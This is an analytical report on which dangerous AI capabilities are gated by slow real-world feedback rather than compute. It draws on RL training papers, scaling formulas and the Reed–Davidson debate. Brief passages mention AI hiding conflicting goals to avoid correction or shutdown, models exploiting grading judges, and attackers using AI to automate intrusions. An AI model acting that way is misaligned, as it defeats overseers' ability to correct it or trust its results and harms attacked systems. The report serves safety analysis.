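# Which dangerous AI capabilities are held back by slow real-world feedback rather than by computing power

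## How AI systems learn skills, and which skills count as dangerous

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn partly from existing text and partly from practice. Practice is fastest when a computer can mark each attempt. A program can often check a piece of code in seconds, and a developer with enough machines can check thousands of attempts at once. Feedback on many other skills takes longer. A cell culture needs days to grow before anyone can tell whether a procedure worked, and a political campaign runs for months before the votes are counted.

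This unevenness matters for safety because some of these skills are dangerous capabilities, which would let an AI system, or a person using one, cause large-scale harm. Developers are buying a great deal of computing power, so a dangerous skill that lacks only computing power will probably arrive soon. One that lacks results from the outside world may take longer, however many chips its developer owns. A skill is feedback-gated if additional real-world results would improve it more than extra computing power would, and compute-gated if the reverse is true. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how AI systems learn.

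### Learning from text

A language model, the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

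Training produces a model with broad knowledge of grammar, facts, programming languages and scientific findings. Much of the training text also records outcomes. When a biologist publishes the temperature above which a certain cell line dies, the model learns in a fraction of a second what may have taken the biologist two weeks to find. But it can learn only what somebody observed and wrote down. Laboratories publish their successes far more readily than their failures, and much practical know-how is never written down.

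### Learning from graded attempts

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to favour attempts that score well. The model practises through graded attempts, each of which is one try at a task followed by a signal of how well it went. The cycle of attempt, outcome and adjustment is called a feedback loop.

Training depends heavily on who or what grades the model's attempts. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute reliably, such as whether an answer matches the known solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave one of the first full public descriptions of this method at scale. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced more than five million graded attempts. The model received no demonstrations of how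 to reason, and the rewards covered only the final answer and its format. Its score on a hard mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a second neural network as a judge on these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

A coding task shows the loop in more detail. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, built 5,545 such tasks out of open-source software and trained a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi on them. One task goes roughly like this:

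1. The model receives a software project from which someone (in practice, another AI system) has removed a working feature, along with a description of what the feature should do.
2. It makes 32 separate attempts to rebuild the feature. In each one it can read files, write code and run checks of its own.
3. When an attempt ends, a grading program brings in tests that the model could not see and runs them. The attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
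4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

The fourth step rests on a short formula. If *r* is the score of one attempt, then

advantage = (*r* − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

and the algorithm makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only one attempt passes, it gets about +5.6: a rare success pulls hard. And if all 32 fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches nothing.

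A learner that never succeeds gains nothing from fast grading, so a skill can stall even when results come quickly. Ye and colleagues discard tasks that a screening model always passes or always fails. They say the tests for such tasks may be faulty, or the tasks may be too easy or too hard. Another reason to discard them is that when every attempt gets the same score, the learner has no difference between attempts to learn from.

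Each batch contained 32 tasks, so each round of practice produced about a thousand graded attempts. After training, the model's score on DeepSWE, a separate test of software repair, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%, and its score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to work it had not practised, an effect known as transfer.

All this is possible because software is easy to copy and reset. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that runs every attempt in a fresh, sealed-off copy of the project. The system restricts network access and hides the project's past versions so that the model can't look up the answer. A failed attempt uses up only machine time. Nobody can copy and reset a flask of cells or an electorate this way.

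Even in coding, though, good graded tasks take work to build. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to better coding agents is training infrastructure, including realistic environments with tests that run, and that model size matters less. The *CodeMidas* experiments support this, since a model trained on 3,000 carefully filtered tasks beat one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. Developers have responded by building environments in bulk. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes more than 10,000, drawn from real software problems in nine programming languages. AI agents now do much of the construction, as they did for Ye and colleagues. When feedback for coding runs short, developers can therefore use computing power to produce much of what they need, but coding is unusual in this respect and a poor guide to other fields.

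### Learning while in use

A model can still get new information after training, when people are using it. A program called the harness carries out the model's requests to open a file, search the web or run a test, and returns the results. If a test fails, for example, a coding agent can change its approach and try again within the same job. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that developers can alter the harness without changing the model's parameters.

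This is also a feedback loop, but what the model learns is lost after the job unless the system stores notes or the developer uses records of the work in later training. Otherwise, the next job starts from the same parameters as the last. The loop is also limited by how quickly results arrive. If a laboratory test takes four days, the agent must wait that long before it can adjust its work to the result.

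### What computing power buys

With more computing power, developers can pretrain a larger model on more text. When the model is in use, it can reason at greater length and make more tries before settling on an answer. In reinforcement learning, it can make more attempts, and if a program grades them, more computing power also allows more grading.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this last purchase goes. They spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

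*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the computing power used, *R* the share solved at that point, *R*₀ the share solved at the start and *A* the ceiling that the curve approaches. *M* is the amount of computing power that delivers half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. If *B* = 1, for example, ten times *M* delivers 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times *M* delivers 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

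The formula for that ceiling holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems; extra computing in these experiments meant going over the same problems more times. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and a technical fix to the original model's numerical precision raised its estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A flattening curve shows that more of the same practice has stopped helping, but it doesn't show that the learner has run out of real-world results.

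Computing power alone can't supply an outcome nobody has observed. A model asked for a thousand ways to grow a difficult type of cell could write them all in an hour, but the training formula above needs a score for each one, and there are no scores until somebody grows the cells. The model could use its own predictions as scores, but training would then push it towards whatever it already predicted, including its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between mathematics and programming, where models can usefully generate their own training data because a program can check the result, and fields without such checks, where errors risk compounding from one generation of models to the next.

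Computing power can replace some real-world feedback. It can work out what follows from known rules and extract more from old records than people have. It can also run a simulator, a program that models part of the world and produces outcomes faster or more cheaply than real trials. In a flight simulator, for example, a pilot can crash a hundred times in an afternoon. A simulator's value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its outcomes match real ones, and a flight simulator's fidelity comes from measurements of real aircraft. When two outcomes both fit everything on record, more calculation can't determine which will happen. How often that situation arises in fields such as virology or politics is an open question, and much of the disagreement about the pace of AI depends on the answer.

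### Four families of dangerous skill

Four kinds of skill come up again and again in discussions of large-scale harm from AI.

- **Cyber operations** means breaking into, spying on or disabling computer systems; the fear is of large, sophisticated attacks on things like power grids, including by people who could not have mounted them unaided.
- **Laboratory biology** means growing, altering and handling living organisms; the fear is that AI help will put a biological weapon within reach of many more people.
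- **Persuasion** means changing what people believe or do; the fear is of manipulation aimed at whole populations, or at a few people who make high-stakes decisions.
- **Strategic deception** means misleading others over time in order to reach a goal; the fear is that an AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions will hide the conflict until nobody can correct it or shut it down.

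The list is close to the one in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their legal duties. The chapter, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request, names four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that follow the code must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code treats deception as one possible source of loss of control and gives strategic deception no entry of its own. It lists long-range planning separately, among the capabilities that can give rise to risk.

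Developers watch for these skills as well. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run their own tests.

### Acquiring a skill and using it

How fast an AI system can acquire a dangerous skill and how fast anyone can use that skill to do harm are separate questions, and their answers can differ by years. People often confuse the two.

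Some obstacles to using an AI system would remain even if its skills were perfect. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems which match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. Harmful uses face similar obstacles. Some experts think a novice who wants a biological weapon would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures, however good the AI's advice. For a propagandist, getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it.

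These barriers are higher in some places than in others, and criminals don't wait for regulators. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. A lack of attacks is therefore weak evidence that AI systems lack a skill, though a high test score is also weak evidence that an attack is near.

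A model also has to learn a skill only once, because anyone who holds its parameters can copy them. If a company spent two years collecting laboratory results and trained a model on them, every copy of the model would have the resulting skill immediately. Competitors might not need the two years either, because developers can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to produce a highly capable one. Slow feedback may therefore delay the first system with a given skill much longer than it delays the second.

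The rest of this report is mainly about how AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities. It also covers the use of those capabilities where one slow event delays both. For example, a three-week laboratory experiment delays a person who wants to make something dangerous, and it equally delays the result a model might have learned from.

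## What it means for slow feedback to hold a skill back

A skill is feedback-gated if it would improve more with ten times as many real-world outcomes to learn from than with ten times the computing power, holding the other fixed in each case. The test compares the two because nearly every skill would improve with more of either.

### The ten-times test

Economists have a name for the quantity behind this comparison. An elasticity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose a model's error rate on some task follows

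error = *k* × *C*^(−*a*) × *D*^(−*b*)

where *C* is computing power, *D* is the number of real outcomes, and *k*, *a* and *b* are constants. The skill is feedback-gated if *b* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2, for example, ten times the computing power removes 11% of the errors and ten times the outcomes removes 37%.

Those two values are only illustrations, but experiments have found curves of this shape. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on mathematics problems. The error rate fell, following a power law in computing power and, in a separate fit, a power law in the amount of training data.

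One reason for choosing ten times is that developers will have that much more computing power fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which makes a tenfold increase in just under two years. That growth will improve a compute-gated skill, but it won't make elections more frequent or cells divide faster.

"Real outcomes" here means results that have to come from the world outside the computer. When a coding agent runs a software test, a computer produces the result, so it counts as computing rather than real-world feedback.

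A developer can also train on the same fixed set of outcomes more than once. Tan and colleagues kept total practice constant and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repeats did no significant harm, but at 100 the model began to overfit, meaning that it learned those particular problems at the expense of new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a similar decline in pretraining, where the value of repeated text decays exponentially. So a skill may be compute-gated while more training on old records still improves it, and become feedback-gated afterwards.

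Which outcomes the developer gets also matters. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and coverage. Ten thousand more results from an easy cell line add quantity, but the developer may learn very little from them about a difficult one. The developer also can't count on practice in a convenient field to make up for missing data in another. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics barely improved the models' code or science answers, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

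Whether slow feedback holds a skill back also depends on the learner's sample efficiency, which is how much it improves per graded attempt. A system with very high sample efficiency might need only a handful of real outcomes. Forethought expects AI systems to help design learning methods that match people's sample efficiency. If so, some skills that are feedback-gated now will stop being so, even if experiments get no faster.

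Measuring *a* and *b* for a dangerous skill would be difficult. An easier substitute is to ask people who do the work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A virologist or a campaign strategist could answer a similar question about outcomes and computing power. It would help to keep the "both" option, because some skills may need more of the two together and gain little from either alone.

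### Other things that can be missing

Suppose a laboratory is growing cells with advice from an AI system, and the cells keep dying. Slow feedback is the obstacle only if nobody knows what is killing the cells and the way to find out is to grow more of them. If the model could find the answer by combining papers it has already read, more computing power might solve the problem. Another laboratory might already know the answer and could share it by email. Or the laboratory might lack an ingredient, or a licence to buy it.

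Slow feedback is sometimes hard to tell apart from other obstacles. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by doing. A learner has to practise and wait for results to acquire it, even though it looks like ordinary missing knowledge because somebody already has it. Lack of materials or licences can also limit feedback, since someone who can't get the ingredient can't make the attempt, but then outcomes are scarce without being slow. The difference is important for security because an attacker with money, or with no regard for the law, can often get round a shortage but can do little to speed up a cell culture that takes two weeks.

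*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives a broader list of what intelligence alone can't overcome. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and wrote the essay mainly about AI's benefits. He borrows from economics the idea that an air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots, and he names five factors that would run short if intelligence were plentiful.

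- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
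- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Only the slow pace of real-world events and the need for data count as a shortage of feedback. In the ten-times test, a chaotic system would stay unpredictable, or nearly so, whether we had ten times as many observations or ten times the computing power. Human constraints, such as the rules on clinical trials, do little to slow a criminal.

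Amodei adds that limits that are strict in the short run can loosen later. A clever enough AI system might shorten the delay itself, for example by inventing a test in cultured cells to replace a much slower one in live animals. A skill that is feedback-gated now may therefore not stay that way.

### AI research as the contrasting case

In AI research, by contrast, experiments run on chips, so more chips mean more results. Researchers test a new training method by training a model with it and looking at the scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of released models. Forethought points out that AI companies also have unlimited access to the setting where the work happens, because it is their own offices and data centres.

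Even so, researchers disagree about how much computing power limits the field. Some expect AI systems to take over the research and speed it up enormously on existing chips. Sceptics reply that a million brilliant researchers would still have to queue for machines to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument with a standard formula from economics:

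pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, and unlimited labour on today's chips can raise the pace to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. That limit is about six times today's pace if ρ is −0.4, a figure that comes from American manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

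Forethought considers manufacturing a poor guide to AI research, because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and reduce the computing power each one needs. It tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone will increase the effective training capacity of a given stock of chips 100,000-fold within a year.

The direct evidence is mostly inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input easily replaces the other and near 0 when each is useless alone. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted the number of experiments a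 company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The first estimate implies that computing power and staff can easily replace each other and the second implies that they can't, though both use the same 27 yearly observations.

Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. The 90% estimate for OpenAI would mean that research used nine times as much as training. Different definitions may explain part of this very large gap.

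Both camps are arguing about inputs that a developer can buy or may soon be able to automate, and this separates AI research from virology. But some feedback in AI research is slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that certain innovations help mainly in very large training runs, which can take months. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI assistance to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. Research taste, the ability to pick questions worth pursuing, may be even slower to learn, because a bad choice can take a long time to become apparent.

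### What makes a task easy to practise

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and breaks ease of checking into five properties.

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
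3. **Scale:** many checks can run at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

Software repair does well on all of these except perhaps the last, since a test usually gives only a pass or a fail. Wei suggests averaging over many examples to address this. Diets do much worse. Anyone can invent one in a moment (Wei's example is "eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

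The word "law" is a bit strong. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of those benchmarks have the first four properties. But as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. We would therefore expect to see success on checkable tests if the law were true, but also if researchers rarely tested anything else.

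The properties also differ in how much they matter. Noise is more forgivable than it sounds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by researchers at Cognichip AI and the University of Toronto, analyses training with an unreliable checker. The result depends on

*J* = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass.

A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. When *J* is above zero, errors mostly slow learning without misdirecting it, and experiments on programming tasks found the predicted boundary at zero. But those experiments used artificial errors. If a judge has a consistent weakness, such as favoring confident answers, the model can exploit it.

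Wei's list suits tasks where failure is harmless. For dangerous skills, three more properties matter, and the first is how harmful a failed attempt is. A failed intrusion can lead investigators to the intruder, and a failed laboratory procedure can infect the person doing it. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) similarly notes that in medicine and robotics, deploying each new version of a system to collect data brings costs and risks. One efficient learning algorithm of the time went through half a million to a million versions while learning standard simulated tasks.

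Some attempts also can't be undone. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, argued that a practice environment has to be resettable so that the learner can start again. The group comparison used in reinforcement learning depends on this, because it assumes all 32 attempts began from the same place. A voter who has read one message can't unread it, so a second message reaches a slightly different voter.

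The last property is whether the target adapts. Software companies fix the flaws that attackers use, and people grow wary of tricks they have seen before, so old results become less useful. Suppose a learner collects 26 results a year and each loses half its usefulness every year. The useful stock levels off at the equivalent of about 38 new results (26 × 1.44), whereas it would keep growing if the target didn't adapt.

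### Successive rounds and parallel attempts

Delay puts a limit on practice that is easy to calculate. If a learner waits for each result before trying again, then

rounds per year = one year ÷ delay.

The following figures are illustrations, and they ignore the time needed to prepare each new attempt.

| Delay before the result | Possible example | Successive rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | A short software test | About 3.15 million |
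| 1 hour | A small model-training experiment | 8,760 |
| 4 days | A quick laboratory test | 91 |
| 2 weeks | A cell-culture experiment | 26 |
| 3 months | A follow-up survey of voters | 4 |

At one step every two weeks, the 10,400 steps of the *DeepSeek-R1* training run would have taken 400 years.

The obvious remedy is to make many attempts at once. A thousand flasks give a thousand results in the same fortnight, so

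graded attempts per year = rounds per year × attempts per round.

The thousand flasks yield 26,000 results a year, but the learner gets only 26 chances to adjust its approach. How much this matters depends on what it is trying to learn.

Slow feedback sometimes hardly matters. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies the choice between two medical treatments when doctors see results only in batches. It measures the benefit patients lose by getting the worse treatment while doctors are still finding out which one that is. For 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the paper's worst-case bounds work out at about 464 units of loss with two batches, 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 when doctors update after every patient. When the options are known and the task is to pick the best, a slow trial with many participants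 does nearly as well as a fast one, even with only four rounds of results.

Reinforcement learning of language models also tolerates a good deal of parallelism. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the number of mathematics problems per update from 64 to 4,096, with eight attempts at each. Up to 1,024 problems, the model learned about as much per attempt whatever the batch size, once the researchers had adjusted the size of each update to match. Doubling the batch therefore roughly halved the number of rounds. At 2,048 and 4,096 the pattern broke down. The paper uses an established formula for this:

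rounds needed = minimum rounds × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

Suppose the minimum is 100 rounds and each round takes two weeks. Training with batches of the critical size takes 200 rounds, or 7.7 years. Batches ten times larger cut that to 110 rounds, or 4.2 years. No batch size can cut it below 100 rounds, or 3.8 years. These figures apply to one family of training methods. A learner that draws more from each batch, as a good scientist does, would have a lower minimum.

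Parallel attempts help least when the later stages of a task are out of reach until the earlier ones work. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that for a broad class of such problems, the number of rounds must grow nearly in proportion to the number of stages, even if each round contains a very large sample. In the paper's example, a course of medical treatment, patients may drop out if the first stage fails, and doctors then learn nothing about the later stages.

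Imagine a combination lock with twelve dials of ten settings each, where the learner sees the next dial only after setting the current one correctly. Ten attempts per round cover every setting of one dial, so opening the lock takes twelve rounds. A thousand attempts per round cover every combination of three dials, which cuts the total to four rounds, and a million cut it to two. Each tenfold increase in parallel attempts adds only one more dial per round.

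Breaking a task into parts and using prior knowledge can both reduce this delay, and both matter for dangerous skills. If the learner can practise each dial separately, 120 attempts in a single round are enough to open the whole lock. Breaking up a task can therefore remove most of the delay, provided that the parts are separable. Prior knowledge helps by reducing the number of settings to try. If reasoning can narrow each dial from ten plausible settings to two, 1,024 attempts cover every combination of ten dials in one round. Computing power used for such reasoning can save time even when it can't replace the experiment.

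Amodei thinks that many of biology's most important discoveries, perhaps the majority, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. But parallel workers tend to duplicate effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of AI research, where doubling the effort can less than double the rate of progress.

Recording many people at once doesn't show what happens over a longer period. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would give AI systems 300 years of recorded work. The recordings would cover a great many situations, but they would miss any consequence that appeared after the fourth month.

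### How noise multiplies the attempts

A software test usually gives the same answer twice, and people don't. To find out whether one message persuades better than another, a researcher has to show each to a group large enough for individual differences to average out. The usual formula for the size of each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the spread of people's answers (their standard deviation) and δ is the difference that the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size.

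Suppose a study compares two messages whose effects on opinion differ by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The study needs about 2,450 people per group, or 4,900 in all, to detect that difference. If the difference is only 1 point, the study needs four times as many people, or 9,800 per group. But if the difference is as large as the standard deviation, as it may be when one laboratory method works and another kills the cells, 16 per group is enough.

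A model in training doesn't need that much certainty about each comparison. It can learn from many noisy scores if they are right on average, so noise mainly raises the number of attempts it needs. The formula is a better guide to what a developer needs to establish that one version is more persuasive than another.

A larger sample reduces noise in feedback but not delay. A researcher with enough money can survey 4,900 people in one afternoon, so a skill with noisy feedback may still be quick to practise. But if the researcher needs to know what those people believe three months later, a larger survey doesn't shorten the wait. Feedback that is both noisy and slow is especially limiting, because a year has room for only four rounds and a study that turns out to be too small uses up one of them.

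### Questions to ask of each skill

The case that slow feedback holds a skill back is strongest when results come slowly, each stage depends on the one before, and no faster test can replace the real outcome. A long delay alone isn't enough, because a developer may need only a few rounds of feedback, or may have a good simulator and need real-world results only for a final check. One skill can have both fast and slow parts, so it is best to assess each part separately.

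- **Delay:** how long after an attempt does its real outcome appear?
- **Cost:** what does a failure cost in money, injury or exposure?
- **Parallelism:** how many attempts can run at once, and do later ones have to wait for earlier results?
- **Noise:** how many repetitions does it take to tell a better attempt from a worse one?
- **Reversibility:** can the learner restore the starting conditions and try again?
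- **Adaptation:** does the target change in response, and how soon do old results go out of date?
- **Simulation:** is there a simulator faithful enough that what a model learns in it also works outside?

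## The argument that the outside world limits how fast AI learns

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly accepted that machines would probably become smarter than people. But he argued that a superhuman AI could read everything ever published about ageing and still not know how cells age, because nobody has run most of the experiments it would need. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is.

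Kelly was mostly writing about discovery. More recent authors apply the same reasoning to skills that people already have. The fullest version comes from Tom Reed, who used to work at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A system gets good at a task only by practising it.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no records of practice to train on.
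3. Simulators can't generate the missing practice.
4. So most skills have to wait until people put AI systems to work in the world and collect the results.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that an AI system improving itself inside a sealed data centre would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at anything else.

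The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish AI methods, which can improve very fast, from applications, which improve only as organisations try them on real work.

Reed argues against the forecast that AI systems will automate AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything. But a system could be dangerous without being that capable. Someone could accept Reed's whole argument and still expect a system trained without contact with the outside world to master one or two dangerous skills, so each step of the argument needs to be checked for particular skills as well as for general intelligence.

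### Practice and transfer

Reed's main evidence that skill needs practice is that AI systems have uneven abilities. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. This fits the idea that models are good at whatever they have practised better than the idea that a single general ability grows with each new model. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments where developers' models can practise. The company describes an engineer spending a week on one environment to correct a single failure in a leading model.

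That description is already out of date for coding, where AI agents now build thousands of environments. Other fields still depend on people who are hard to find. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for teaching models to resist hidden malicious instructions. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he told the news site Transformer that the work needs expert attackers and that only a limited number are available to hire.

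The obvious objection is that practice at one task can help with another. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggests that a model might practise on games, code and tasks inside its developer's own offices, and then need very little real experience elsewhere. For example, she imagines that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000.

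Those numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, transfer could greatly shorten the time needed to learn a slow skill. For a laboratory that can produce 1,000 results every two weeks, reducing the results needed from ten million to 10,000 would cut the time from about 385 years to 20 weeks.

Cotra thinks two abilities matter most: noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, and learning without huge amounts of data. She considered both to be below human level in 2025. If both reached human level, she argued, AI systems might become reliable in new settings without long practice in each.

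Some evidence suggests that training in one field can improve performance in others. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, notes that adding computer code to pretraining improved models' performance on logical problems unrelated to code. Models trained on mathematics and programming also learned to spot an error, go back and try another approach, which is useful in almost any field. Tan and colleagues' experiments found weak transfer from mathematics, which is a good reason for caution about narrow practice, but Cotra's hope depends on practice across a great many fields, which they didn't test.

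Toner's guess is somewhere in between. She expects developers to find ways to grade work automatically in a few more fields, and she expects transfer to reduce the practice needed in many others to hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples each. Collecting that many would be easy for legal drafting. But if a task's outcome takes three months to appear and each attempt has to build on the last, even a few hundred examples could be a serious obstacle.

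### Records that don't exist

Reed explains why practice data is so scarce by asking how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have been very painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks are now where coding would be without the internet.

Plenty of text about those tasks exists, but Reed argues that most of it describes the work rather than being the work itself. A model that learns to predict published programs is learning to write programs, because the text is the programmer's finished product, whereas a general's memoir is only a story about commanding an army. Reed compares training on such descriptions to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Dominion, a popular card game with a lot of strategy advice online. He says Claude can write convincingly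 about how to win it but doesn't play it very well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to tacit knowledge, which differs from one organisation to the next. They expect that AI systems will have to learn it sector by sector, and for complex tasks perhaps one organisation at a time. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy would stop developers from pooling what they learn.

This seems right for a lot of office work, but it applies to some dangerous skills more than others. When someone publishes a program for breaking into a computer, the text is the tool itself, as with other code, whereas a published laboratory protocol only describes work that someone did by hand.

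### Learning from less

A system that learned as efficiently as a person might not need many records, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argued to the publication Transformer. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's driverless taxis needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Davidson argues that people's ability to learn from so little shows that such learning is clearly possible, and that automated AI researchers will probably find a way to match it soon.

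In Davidson's account, an AI's method of learning carries over to new fields even if its skills don't, so developers could test the method on digital tasks. If one system quickly learned to practise law, play Pokémon and predict which drugs would work, they would have good reason to think it could learn other things quickly too. A small sample of real-world tasks might be enough to confirm this.

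A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is drawing on years of earlier experience. By age 16, they have been awake for about 90,000 hours, during which they have judged distances, guessed what other people were about to do and ridden in cars. This partly supports Davidson, because it is a striking case of broad earlier experience reducing the practice a new skill needs. But the teenager got that experience in the same physical world as the road, whereas an AI system in a data centre would get its experience from text, games and simulated tasks. The two sides disagree about whether that is close enough.

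Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that one breakthrough will make learning efficient everywhere. They point out that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

Reed replies to Davidson that no learner, however sample-efficient, can learn from data that doesn't exist. For example, he doubts that any AI company has records that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most.

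Reed is right that there is no data today, so a system must get some from the world before it can master the task. But it doesn't follow that the system needs a lot, as Reed's argument requires. An efficient learner might test three drone prototypes, learn from their crashes and be close to mastering the task a month later. The length of the wait depends on how many successive rounds the task demands and the delay in each, and neither can be inferred from the lack of data today.

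Reed anticipates something like this, imagining a system that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but learns from it at superhuman speed. He doubts that anyone could build it, because researchers would need unfamiliar problems to test which learning methods cope best with them, and he thinks a data centre would run short of these. Davidson would presumably answer that developers can hold back some digital fields during training and use them as the test. That works if how well a system learns a new digital field is a good guide to how well it would learn in a factory or a war, but nobody has shown whether it is.

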